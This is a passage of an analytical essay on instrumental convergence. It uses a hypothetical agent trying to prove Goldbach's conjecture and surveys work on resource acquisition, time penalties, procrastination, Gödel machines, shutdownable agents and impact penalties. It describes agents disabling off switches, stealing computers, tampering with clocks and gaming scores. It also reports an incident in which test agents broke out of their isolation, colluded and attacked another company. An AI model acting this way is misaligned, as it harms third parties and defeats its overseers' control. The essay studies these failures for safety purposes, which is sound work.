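
Bostrom illustrates this with an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each further batch of tests is worth much less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and acquiring resources for tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

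Suppose the agent has written a proof and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is faulty. A new check would catch a fault nine times out of ten, and the agent would then have an even chance of finding a correct proof instead. The check adds 0.001 · 0.9 · 0.5, or 0.00045, to the agent's expected utility. If the check finds nothing, the chance of a fault drops to about 1 in 10,000, and the next check is worth about a tenth as much. The value of further checks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

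These figures assume that the checks fail independently. Running the same program twice on the same machine would mostly repeat the same errors, so the agent needs different checkers on different hardware, and then ways to test the hardware, which is why rechecking can use so many resources. But the agent has no reason to look for faults if it has no way to replace a faulty proof, since, as Bostrom notes, information that will never affect a decision has no value.

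A real machine might stop by accident. If it stores probabilities to about 16 digits, its confidence rounds to exactly 1 after 13 or so successful checks. Stopping and continuing then have the same expected utility, so whether the machine stops depends on how it breaks ties, which the programmer may never have thought about.

### If there is no proof to find

If Goldbach's conjecture is independent of the axioms, no correct proof or disproof exists, and no amount of searching will produce one. The agent doesn't know this. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.8 that a proof or disproof exists. After searching the places where it had a 50% chance of finding one if it exists, it lowers that probability to

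0.8 · 0.5 / (0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

Once the agent has searched enough to have a 99% chance of finding a proof if one exists, the probability that one exists is about 0.04. Proofs have no maximum length, so that chance never reaches 100%. Each further stage of the search takes more resources and is less likely to find a proof, but giving up has no chance of finding one. An agent could therefore use far more resources on an impossible problem than on one it can solve.

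The agent can't end its search by proving that no proof exists, at least not from the same axioms. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so proving that a statement has no proof would also prove the axioms consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The programmer could also count it as a success if the agent uses stronger axioms to prove that the statement is independent of the original ones. This would help if such a proof exists, but the stronger axioms may not settle whether the statement is independent either.

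### A world made of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of Omohundro's argument into theorems. In their model, the world consists of n regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action can change the region's state, and it can use up resources or produce new ones, which the agent can then use in any region. Resources can be energy, matter, machines or techniques.

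Utility depends only on the final states s₁ to sₙ:

U(s₁, …, sₙ) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent chooses the sequence of actions that ends with the highest total. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. Suppose the Goldbach agent's laboratory is one region and a nearby city is another. The agent is indifferent to the city because U depends only on whether the laboratory ends up with a proof.

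Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that may need resources to get started but never loses any, and that produces something new along the way. They have in mind things like solar panels, which return the energy it takes to build them. Their first theorem is that if an agent is indifferent to a region and has an optimal plan that leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch there, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. The agent won't necessarily follow that plan, because others may be equally good.

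The second, stronger theorem applies when a cheap lunch in the region would enable a plan that achieves more utility elsewhere than the agent could achieve without the region's resources. In that case, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. A plan that takes nothing from the region achieves less utility elsewhere, and it can't make up the difference inside the region because the agent doesn't care what happens there. A third theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the agent still takes the resources whenever they raise utility elsewhere by more than Δ.

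An agent could satisfy the theorem without stripping a region of its resources, for example by putting one solar panel on an empty roof. The evidence for stripping comes from a toy world called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of cells that contain 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

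Suppose the laboratory and the city have four cells each, the laboratory's cells are all 0, and the city has a weight of zero. If the agent leaves the city alone, it has to burn two of the laboratory's cells to change the other two to 1s. If it burns all four of the city's cells, it can change all four of the laboratory's cells to 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that when the other regions have enough 0s to begin with, every optimal plan burns all of the city's cells or all but one.

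Giving the city a positive weight doesn't save it, because the agent then burns its cells or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. If the people there care about a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, they lose it either way.

The agent in this example acquires more resources because its utility function always rewards another 1. The Goldbach function has a maximum of 1, so if the laboratory's own resources are enough for a proof, resources from the city can't increase the agent's utility, and the second theorem doesn't apply. The agent in the model also knows the exact outcome of every plan, so it has no reason to recheck anything. The argument about endless rechecking depends on uncertainty, which the theorems don't cover.

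Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems don't really cover the need for computation either. An agent that knows the outcome of every plan already knows which text is a proof and can just print it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, and say that a model of limited agents might reveal further incentives, including one to acquire computing power. They suggest a rough substitute, in which certain resources allow the agent to act more often. Their paper uses Minsky's machine as an illustration, but the theorems fit an agent short of energy or materials better than one short of time to think.

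Other assumptions also make seizing resources look easier than it is. In the model, regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and the agent isn't part of the world. Extra resources can never hurt it, whereas a real agent that stole a large cluster might attract attention. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model can handle other agents only if the agent has some general way to predict what happens in their regions.

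The model is more useful for testing the claim that a powerful agent would leave people alone because space has plenty of resources. Resources elsewhere don't protect a region if the agent makes a net gain by taking what is there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that each square meter of land on Earth receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. That is an average of about 116 watts, enough to run a small computer. They also address the suggestion that intelligent agents would rather trade than steal. In the model, an agent trades when trading gets it more than force would. A Goldbach agent would rent processors if renting gave it a better chance of finding a proof, and would stop renting once it could safely take them.

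Even people who accept the theorems can doubt how much they predict about actual machines. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, put the claim that power is useful for most goals into a general decision-theoretic framework. He found at least some truth in it but thought it might be of limited use for prediction. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, divides the claim into two parts: many kinds of agents will find power helpful for their goals, and they will therefore pursue it. Computers clearly help in finding proofs, so in the Goldbach case the doubtful part is whether the agent would therefore pursue them.

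### A prover that knows only mathematics

If a prover can only add lines to a formal proof, and it models only the axioms, the rules and the lines it has written so far, it can't consider seizing a data center. It has no way to represent a data center and no action that would affect one. More hardware would let it examine more lines per second but wouldn't give it any new kinds of plan.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues against Omohundro that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. On this view, it is impossible by definition for a chess program to look for ways to win outside of chess, even with enormous computing power.

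The two sides are partly talking about different machines. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro says that his argument applies whether a system is built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. But he defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by acting in the world. A theorem prover that plans a robot's movements fits this definition, while one that only adds lines to a proof fits it badly. His chess robot can rob a bank because it has a body and a model of banks, which a chess program lacks.

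We can describe the confined prover with a utility function that gives 1 for a finished proof, even if the prover doesn't compare possible actions by their effects on the world. We could similarly describe a rock as maximizing the extent to which it stays where it is. The resource argument applies only to a machine that does compare actions this way and has seizing computers among its options.

Builders have a practical reason to restrict a prover to proof steps, because the restriction that makes it harmless also makes it faster. If the prover has 100 possible proof steps at each point, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, sequences of ten steps. If it can also choose among 10,000 actions in the outside world, the number rises to about 10⁴⁰. An exhaustive search then takes about 10²⁰ times as long, and nearly all of the added sequences are useless for mathematics. The prover's owners can still buy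 more processors for it, but they will take the price into account.

A narrow model has less of an advantage when the search can quickly discard useless options, and a few outside actions might be very valuable. Asking a mathematician or renting a thousand processors could save more time than any single proof step. A builder who wants the strongest possible prover may therefore give it a wider model that includes such actions.

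### Provers with general knowledge and tools

It can also be unclear which goal a trained system has learned. Suppose its trainers reward it for solving math problems, and it can solve them only by thinking. Its goal might be to solve them by thinking, or to solve them by any means possible. Both goals lead to the same behavior during training, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. They could lead to different behavior later, when somebody gives the system a web browser and a credit card.

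Some people would say that the goal is the same in both cases and only the range of plans the system considers is different. Either way, the programmer still has a difficulty, because an agent that runs its reasoning on stolen processors is still solving the mathematical problem by thinking about it. To rule that out, she has to specify whose hardware it may run on, which is a condition on the outside world.

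A system that only writes mathematics may be less confined than it seems. Meituan's prover learned to edit the text around a theorem, which its trainers hadn't thought of. This failure of confinement stayed within the file and is no evidence that the prover wanted more computers. But Lean can also run programs contained in a file while processing it, so a prover that writes Lean code may be able to affect the computer it runs on unless someone isolates it.

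A language model with tools is much less like the confined prover. Its training data covers data centers, cloud accounts and passwords, so it can describe a plan to get more computing power, and with network access it can try to carry the plan out. Acquiring resources is therefore not impossible by definition for such a system. Whether it will try depends on what it has learned to do, and the four premises alone can't settle that, because no one has written a utility function into it.

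In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that some of the tasks were impossible to solve legitimately, which OpenAI hadn't intended. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on a board they had set up without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

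Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet access. They often reasoned that it was a general capability that might help the group, without having a specific plan to use it for cheating. This closely resembles what Omohundro predicted, even though the agents' instructions contained nothing about acquiring resources.

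This case still differs from that of a Goldbach agent. The tasks were about breaking into computer systems, so the agents had the skills to break in and a context in which doing so was normal. A language model working on a proof might never try this. But the agents given impossible tasks were in much the same position as a prover working on an independent conjecture, because in both cases honest work can't succeed and every remaining way to raise the score lies outside the task.

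## What happens when running time enters the utility function?

So far, the Goldbach agent's utility has been 1 if somebody writes a proof, whether next week or in ten thousand years. A programmer who wants to see the proof in her lifetime will add a time term, which is any part of the utility function that depends on how long the agent takes. She may also want the agent to stop searching at some point, which only some time terms achieve.

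### One search scored in four ways

Suppose the agent has the same chance of finding a proof on each day it searches, however long it has already searched. If proofs arrive at a rate of L per day, the chance of having one by day t is 1 − exp(−Lt), and the average wait is 1/L days, or 10 days when L = 0.1. Real research is less regular, because people learn from failed attempts and run out of ideas, but the model makes it easy to compare utility functions.

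Let T be the day on which the agent finds a proof or gives up. The programmer could choose any of these:

- No time term: U = 1 if the agent ever finds a proof, otherwise 0
- Cost: U = 1 − cT if it finds a proof on day T, and −cT if it gives up on day T
- Deadline: U = 1 if it finds a proof by day D, otherwise 0
- Discount: U = exp(−rT) if it finds a proof on day T, and 0 if it never does

Under the cost, an agent that plans to give up after S days expects

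EU = (1 − exp(−LS)) · (1 − c/L)

The second factor doesn't depend on S. If L is greater than c, this factor is positive and a larger S is always better, so the agent searches until it succeeds, and its expected utility is 1 − c/L. With c = 0.01, that is 0.9. If L is less than c, the factor is negative and the agent never starts. The agent has no reason to give up partway, because its prospects on day 50 are the same as on day 1.

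That changes if there may be no proof to find. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent can find a proof, and that L is 0.1 if it can. After t days without success, the probability that it can find one has dropped to 1/(1 + exp(Lt)). Searching for another day adds about L times this probability to the agent's chance of success and lowers its utility by c. The gain equals the loss when the probability reaches 0.1, after ln(9)/0.1, or about 22 days, and the agent then gives up. At the start, this plan has a 44% chance of producing a proof and an expected utility of about 0.29. If the agent can find a proof, it gives up before finding it one time in nine.

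Under the discount, a search is worth L/(L + r) at the start, or 0.909 when r = 0.01. Giving up is worth 0, so the agent never gives up. In the even-chance case, continuing after 100 days of failure is worth only about 0.00004, but this is still more than 0. If Goldbach's conjecture is independent of the axioms, an agent with a discounted utility function will therefore search forever, just as it would without a time term.

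With a deadline of 30 days, the agent has a 95% chance of success and uses all the time and computing power it can get until then. After that, every action has the same utility, so the agent has no reason to continue, stop, or return any computers it has taken. What it does depends on how it breaks ties.

A deadline can also lead agents to start late. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, study agents that have to complete a set number of unpleasant work steps within a fixed number of time steps. Each agent wants the task done but prefers to contribute as little as possible. They find that an agent that can't see what the others are doing tends to delay its share of the work. A Goldbach agent that already knows a proof but dislikes writing it down could similarly wait until just before the deadline.

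Whether a time term limits rechecking depends on when the clock stops. If T is the day on which the agent writes down a valid proof, later checks don't lower its utility, so it can go on checking forever. If T is the day on which it declares itself finished, each day of checking lowers its utility by 0.01. In the earlier rechecking example, the first check added 0.00045 to expected utility, so it is worth making only if it takes less than about 65 minutes. The next is worth making only if it takes less than about six and a half minutes, so this agent soon stops.

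### How an agent can put off the proof forever

Without a time term, the agent expects a utility of 1 whether it starts today, tomorrow or in a thousand years, because a search at a constant rate eventually succeeds with probability 1. No single delay lowers its expected utility, but an agent that always delays never proves anything and gets 0.

An agent that chose a complete plan in advance would avoid this problem, because the plan "never search" scores 0. An agent that makes a new decision each day is more at risk. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice the next day with the same source code. It reasons that tomorrow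 it will either press the button or have an argument that someone will press it later. Either way someone presses the button, so the agent does nothing today. The same reasoning applies every day, so nobody ever presses the button.

The argument depends on the agent's trust in its later self. In the formal version, the agent may replace its default action of pressing the button only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To prove this about waiting, it needs an axiom that everything its later self proves from the same axioms is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, adding such an axiom makes the system inconsistent. An agent that uses only the standard axioms of set theory can't justify waiting in this way, so it presses the button. But for the same reason, it can't approve an obviously harmless rewrite of its own code if the new version would use the same axioms.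 Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle and warn that solving it could bring procrastination back.

Giving each version of the agent different axioms doesn't necessarily help. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories that all include the standard axioms for whole numbers. If each theory proves that the next one is sound, none of them correctly describes the ordinary whole numbers. Such a theory can prove that someone presses the button on some day n, even though no one presses it on day n for any ordinary whole number n.

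A more limited kind of trust is possible. Fallenstein found an infinite series of true theories in which each trusts the next about statements with the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, "for every n, D(n)". The statement "somebody will eventually write a proof" doesn't have this form, because no finite period without a proof can refute it.

With a discount, the agent can sometimes rule out a plan by examining only a finite period. If r is 0.01, a proof found after about day 9.5 is worth less than the 0.909 the agent expects from starting immediately. So any plan with no chance of a proof before then is worse than starting now, and the agent can establish this by examining only those days. Fallenstein and Soares apply this idea to plans in general. They check the new plan at every finite stage, giving it the highest possible score for everything after that stage. The comparison then takes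 the "for every n" form, so the agent can trust its successors' proofs about it.

People may reasonably object that no machine lasts forever. If there is a constant risk h per day that something destroys the agent, its chance of finding a proof first is L/(L + h), so every delay slightly raises the risk that it never finds one. This is the discount formula with h in place of r, but while the programmer sets r, the agent can lower h by guarding its power supply or its off switch. According to Fallenstein and Soares, almost the same paradox also affects a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of formal proofs.

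An agent can also benefit from waiting. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that can use up a reservoir or pay to maintain it for another step. If the agent believes it has infinitely many steps, it keeps maintaining the reservoir and never uses it. A Goldbach agent would be in a similar position if it could attempt a proof only once and its chance of success after t days of preparation were 1 − 2^(−t). Without a time term, another day of preparation is always better, so it never tries. With the 0.01 discount, it prepares for about six days and then tries.

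An agent can prefer earlier results and still procrastinate. In *Rational procrastination*, Schwarz describes a professor who has to make an important phone call but keeps playing a computer game. The professor values present pleasure more than future pleasure, so calling a few hours later always looks better. Suppose the effort of writing down a finished proof lowers an agent's utility by 0.015, each day of delay lowers it by 0.01, and effort counts double on the current day. Writing the proof today lowers utility by 0.03, and writing it tomorrow lowers it by 0.025, so the agent waits. The next day it faces the same comparison. The exponential discount avoids this problem because the relative weight of two dates stays the same as they get closer.

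*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* gives a solution that doesn't need a time term. A sender has to get one bit to a receiver but wants to do no more than necessary, so it skips a round if it believes the receiver will eventually learn the bit anyway. If it expects to send the bit later, it can skip every round. But if it decides that it will never do what it doesn't do now, it has to send the bit immediately. An agent that believed this rule about itself would start on Goldbach's conjecture at once, though the paper notes that people probably wouldn't believe it about themselves.

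### What a faster computer is worth

If the programmer charges for time, the agent has more reason to acquire hardware. Suppose it can pause its search for d days to get computers that make the search 100 times faster. With c = 0.01 and L = 0.1, it then expects 1 − 0.01d − 0.001, compared with 0.9 if it keeps searching on its original machine. The pause is worthwhile if it is shorter than 9.9 days. Under the discount, the corresponding condition is

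exp(−0.01d) · 10/10.01 > 0.1/0.11

which allows a pause of about 9.4 days.

For a speed-up by a factor of k, the longest worthwhile pause under the cost is (1/L) · (1 − 1/k) days, so even a machine that is only twice as fast justifies a pause of up to five days. The cost c doesn't appear in this formula because raising it increases the loss from pausing and the gain from a faster search in the same proportion. Therefore, as long as c stays below L, the programmer can't make the agent less interested in hardware by raising c.

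The effect is larger for harder problems. If L is 0.001, the average search takes 1,000 days, and with a penalty of 0.01 a day the agent would never start the search on its own machine. A hundredfold speed-up raises L to 0.1 and makes the search worth 0.9, so the agent would accept up to 90 days of delay for it. A penalty that the programmer may have chosen to make the agent give up on hard problems therefore gives it a reason to spend up to three months acquiring computers.

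With the 30-day deadline and L = 0.1, the agent could spend up to 29.7 days achieving a hundredfold speed-up and still be as likely to succeed as without it. These figures assume the extra machines can share the search perfectly. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, extra machines can't make the search more than 10 times faster. Under the penalty for running time, that speed-up is worth a pause of up to nine days.

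| Utility function | Value of searching at L = 0.1 | When the agent gives up | Longest worthwhile pause for a hundredfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time term | 1 | Never, but it may never start | Any length, though it gains nothing |
| Cost, c = 0.01 | 0.9 | Never if a proof can certainly be found, after 22 days if the chance is even | 9.9 days |
| Deadline, D = 30 | 0.95 | On day 30, when it becomes indifferent | 29.7 days |
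| Discount, r = 0.01 | 0.909 | Never | 9.4 days |

If the utility function doesn't include running time, an agent that is certain to succeed eventually gains nothing from finishing sooner. The general argument for acquiring resources depends on more computation making a proof more probable. Including running time gives the agent a reason to acquire computers even when it is certain to find a proof without them.

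### Counting steps and reading the clock

The programmer could subtract utility for the agent's own computing steps instead of for days. Suppose one day's worth of steps on the original machine lowers utility by 0.01. A machine that is 100 times faster takes just as many steps to do the same work. The search therefore has a utility of 0.9 on either machine, so the agent has no reason to pause for faster hardware, but it still has a reason to find an algorithm that needs fewer steps, which is probably what the programmer wanted.

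But resting uses no steps, so delay again carries no penalty and the procrastination paradox returns. The agent also benefits from having machines whose steps aren't counted do its work. If it spends one minute on the original machine writing a request to another data center, the penalty is about 0.000007. If the other machines are sure to find a proof, the agent's expected utility rises from 0.9 to almost 1. Penalties for using energy or matter raise the same problem, because the agent can have others do the work.

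An embedded agent can also tamper with the measurement of time. If T is the reading on a particular clock, setting the clock back raises utility, just as forging "proof valid" did when the function scored an observation. The programmer can make this pointless by defining T as the time that actually passes on Earth, but then the agent's world model has to identify that quantity correctly. "Day" is easier to define precisely than "proof", but the programmer still has to specify when T starts and stops. If T stops when the agent says it has given up, but a later proof still earns 1, the agent will immediately say so and keep working.

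*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-rewriting program that can change almost any part of its memory, including its own code, but only the hardware can change the variable called "time". This protects the clock from the program's instructions, but not from physical tampering by a robot arm, which the program might control through its output. The clock counts machine cycles, and Schmidhuber doesn't require these to correspond to a fixed amount of physical time.

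### The fastest program that settles Goldbach's conjecture

The programmer could also score speed by asking for the fastest program that settles Goldbach's conjecture. One very short program prints "true" and another prints "false". Both finish in a fixed, tiny number of steps, and one of them is correct. Nobody knows which one, but the correct program meets the request anyway.

Asking for a proof instead of an answer doesn't fix the problem. If a proof exists, some program stores it as text and prints it. The agent can spend a thousand years finding the proof, put it into such a program, and get an excellent score because only the program's running time counts. Running time is a useful measure for a problem with infinitely many inputs, such as multiplying any two numbers, because no finite program can store all the answers. Goldbach's conjecture is a single question, so the work lies in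 finding the program.

Levin search, a method by Leonid Levin, includes that cost. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains that it runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the total time. These are the same weights that AIXI gives to programs. Levin search verifies every output, which for Goldbach's conjecture means applying Check, and it stops at the first one that passes. If some program p of length ℓ(p) would produce a proof, the total time is at most

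2^ℓ(p) · (running time of p + time to check its output)

Each additional bit in the program doubles this bound. Suppose a program stores a 1,000-bit proof and takes 10,000 steps to print and check it. Under the formula, its bound is at least 10³⁰⁵ steps. A 50-bit program that searched for a trillion steps before printing a proof would have a bound of about 10²⁷ steps. Levin search would therefore finish much sooner with the slow, short program. The programmer could use the same formula as a score, so that an agent can't make its program look fast by storing the answer in it.

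Hutter describes a simpler method, called SIMPLE, for running infinitely many programs on one computer. It gives every second step to the first program, every second remaining step to the second program, and so on. The order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, but programs far down the list wait a very long time.

Hutter's own algorithm avoids the large multiplier in Levin's bound. It starts with an exact specification of a problem and runs three processes. One goes through all formal proofs, looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within a certain time. Another calculates those time limits for the current input. The last gets 80% of the computing time and runs the program with the best limit found so far. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main difference from Levin's method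 as searching through proofs instead of programs. For any program p that provably solves the problem, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

5 · t(x) + A · s(x) + B

steps on input x. Here t(x) is a proven limit on the running time of p, s(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit, and A and B depend on p but not on x.

If somebody could prove that a faster way to multiply matrices exists, Hutter's algorithm would match its speed to within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices, even if nobody had found the method. But B grows exponentially with the length of the proof that p is correct and fast enough. For a proof of 1,000 bits, B is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

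For Goldbach's conjecture, almost all the work is in B. The program that prints "true" has a tiny t(x), but Hutter's algorithm can use it only after finding a proof that "true" is the right answer, which is a proof of the conjecture itself. The algorithm therefore has to search formal proofs in order of length until it finds one that settles the conjecture, and the programmer could have run that crude search directly. Hutter acknowledges that the constants are tremendous and presents his result partly as a warning about formulas that hide them.

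### When thinking has a price

An agent that loses utility as time passes has to decide how much to think before it acts. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a piece of thinking as an action. Its value is the expected improvement in the agent's final decision minus the utility lost to the time it takes. The Goldbach agent follows this rule when it gives up on day 22, because the expected gain from another day's search no longer exceeds the utility lost. The calculation was easy because we gave the agent L and c. A real agent would have to estimate its chance of a breakthrough, which also takes time, so it needs rough estimates instead of an exact calculation.

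Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass applied the same idea to games. In their theory, players choose programs, and a player's payoff depends on both the outcome of the game and how much computation the program uses. In one example, a player can either say whether a large number is prime or accept a small guaranteed payment. If computation didn't reduce the payoff, the player would always work out the answer. If computation reduces the payoff enough, the guaranteed payment is the better choice, even though the answer follows from facts the player already knows. An agent that declines to start on Goldbach's conjecture because c is greater than L makes the same kind of choice.

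Running time can also matter when the utility function doesn't penalize it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines intelligence for an agent that its environment computes and can modify. The environment's time and space limits apply to the agent's thinking. If the environment changes while the agent is thinking, the agent can miss an opportunity by thinking too slowly.

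Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite its own code, and its utility function can penalize the time it spends searching for proofs that a rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs about the machine itself, using axioms that describe its hardware, code, utility function, and information about the environment. The machine rewrites its code only when it has proved that doing so gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching for a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that waiting for one isn't worthwhile.

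Suppose a Gödel machine is working on Goldbach's conjecture with a utility function that penalizes running time, where L = 0.1 and c = 0.01. It finds a rewrite that takes one day to install and doubles L, which would raise its expected utility from 0.9 to 1 − 0.01 − 0.05, or 0.94. But before installing the rewrite, the machine must prove that it would find a proof faster, which could be very difficult for a problem that nobody knows how to solve. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove.

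Schmidhuber's later paper, also titled *Gödel Machines*, compares the Gödel machine with Hutter's algorithm. Hutter's method ignores the time spent searching for proofs and can never improve its own proof searcher, so the huge constants in its running time never shrink. A Gödel machine could reduce such constants if it proved that the change was useful. It also needs to prove only what matters for its current goal, whereas Hutter's method looks for programs that work on every possible input.

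Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle applies here too. A Gödel machine can't prove its axioms consistent, so it can't show that a successor with the same axioms will reason correctly. For the same reason, it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than doing nothing. If the axioms were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could later prove anything, and it might happen to approve an excellent action.

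### Preferences between histories of equal length

A programmer may want a useful agent that doesn't care how long it runs. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes that an agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length, measured as the number of time steps before the agent receives a shutdown signal. A Goldbach agent of this kind prefers a 30-day history with a proof to one without, but has no preference between a 10-day history with a proof and a 30-day history without one. Thornley defines preferences by behavior, so having no preference means choosing between the two at random.

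Real choices are between uncertain prospects that could each end at several different times. From this rule and some further conditions, Thornley derives that the agent compares actions by adding up their expected utilities for each possible length, ignoring how probable each length is. The agent acts as if it couldn't influence when it will be shut down, even though it knows it can.

Suppose the owner will shut the Goldbach agent down on day 10 or day 30. The agent can search for a proof the whole time, or it can first spend a day disabling the switch, which makes the later date much more likely. It gets a utility of 1 if it has a proof by shutdown, and L is 0.1.

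| | Search the whole time | Disable the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a proof if shutdown comes on day 10 | 0.632 | 0.593 |
| Chance of a proof if shutdown comes on day 30 | 0.950 | 0.945 |
| Chance of shutdown on day 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary expected utility | 0.664 | 0.910 |
| Sum that Thornley's agent compares | 1.582 | 1.538 |

An ordinary agent disables the switch to gain time. Thornley's agent leaves it alone because, whatever the shutdown date, disabling it would take a day the agent could have spent searching. His argument applies whenever resisting shutdown uses resources the agent could have spent on its goal, and he expects that it almost always does. One exception is accidental resistance, for example if the agent builds a data center in the most convenient place and happens to block access to the switch. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down.

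This agent can still plan ahead. It will spend a week on preparation with no immediate benefit if that improves its prospects enough in the longer histories. It also won't put off the proof forever, because each possible shutdown date acts as a deadline. The programmer can also give different lengths different weights. If the weights decline exponentially at rate r, the value of searching is L/(L + r), as it was under the discount. The agent then looks like the one with a constant risk h of destruction, except that Thornley's agent can't gain by changing the weights, whereas the other could gain by reducing h.

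The proposal does little to stop the agent from taking other people's computers. Suppose it could steal machines that double its speed. If it steals them, there is a 99% chance that it is shut down on day 10. If it works honestly, there is a 99% chance that it runs until day 30. An ordinary agent works honestly, because it expects a utility of 0.947 from honest work and only 0.866 from theft. Thornley's agent ignores the change in those probabilities. It steals because the theft raises its chance of a proof from 0.632 to 0.865 if shutdown comes on day 10, and from 0.950 to 0.998 if it comes on day 30.

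Thornley acknowledges this recklessness and gives a similar example about stealing money. He replies that the agent still lets people shut it down, so they can retrain it to avoid theft and try again. This is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown. But the retraining comes after the harm, so his reply is less reassuring if the stolen computers belong to a hospital.

The owner's shutdown policy can also remove the agent's reason to search. Suppose she shuts it down as soon as it prints a proof, or on day 30 if it hasn't found one. Every history that ends before day 30 then contains a proof, and every history that ends on day 30 lacks one. This is true however hard the agent searches, as long as it has some chance of finding a proof on each day. Searching harder only makes the shorter histories more probable, and the agent ignores that change, so it has no reason to search harder.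 To make the agent useful, the owner has to choose the shutdown date without regard to whether it has found a proof.

Thornley discusses another problem, in which the agent prepares for news in advance. Suppose it will learn on day 5 whether its approach to the conjecture is promising. Before then, it could build a robot that blocks the off switch only if the news is good. A larger share of the long histories would then be promising, so the expected utility for that length would go up. Thornley thinks this is unlikely to be a serious problem in practice, because the agent must be able to commit itself in advance, and doing so uses resources. But for an agent with a promising approach and control over a data center, such a robot might take only a small share of its resources.

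He and his colleagues have trained simple reinforcement-learning agents to choose at random between histories of different lengths, and he reports that the method worked well. Those agents are much simpler than an agent that could work on Goldbach's conjecture and plan a theft.

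## Can a resource penalty or a limit on effort keep the agent modest?

Thornley's agent steals computers because its utility function doesn't charge for them. The programmer can add a resource term:

U = V − k · R

A designer can penalize resource use by giving the agent the utility function V − kR, where V is 1 if somebody writes a valid proof and 0 otherwise, R is the quantity of resources used, and k is the penalty per unit. The designer then has to decide what to count in R and how large k should be.

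### Whose resources count?

If R counts only the resources the agent itself uses, the agent can leave the search to a helper program on other people's machines, just as it could when the programmer counted only its own computing steps. The programmer could extend R to everything the agent builds. But the agent could still talk a company into running the search, and R wouldn't count the company's resources because the agent didn't build the company.

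If R counts the resources used by everyone in the world, the agent can no longer avoid the penalty by using helpers or companies. But it also gains utility whenever other people use less. Shutting down a data center that would have used 2,000 processor-days raises the agent's utility by 2, twice as much as a proof does. Its best plan may therefore be to cause blackouts and do no mathematics.

R could instead count departures from a baseline, the difference between what the world uses and what it would have used otherwise. Blackouts then lower utility just as theft does. "Otherwise" is hard to define, and *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the main attempts. If the baseline is the world when the agent started, changes made by other people also count, so the agent has a reason to stop a university from opening a new computing center. If the baseline is the world as it would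 have developed without the agent's actions, the agent has a reason to undo its own effects. V stays at 1 once somebody has written a proof, so the agent could write one and then burn it before it sets off years of new research.

A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Burning the proof then counts as a departure too, so the agent leaves the proof alone. But doing nothing can be harmful, since a self-driving car that does nothing on a curve will crash.

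The choice of unit also matters. Naiff and Goel retell an argument by Stuart Armstrong about an AI that notices it has pushed the Earth slightly off balance, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If R measures displaced mass, killing every human adds far less to R than the shifted orbits do, so the AI would accept those deaths to correct the orbits. Processor-days and joules don't track harm either, because a hospital's computers may use less electricity than a casino's.

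### Why k has no safe default

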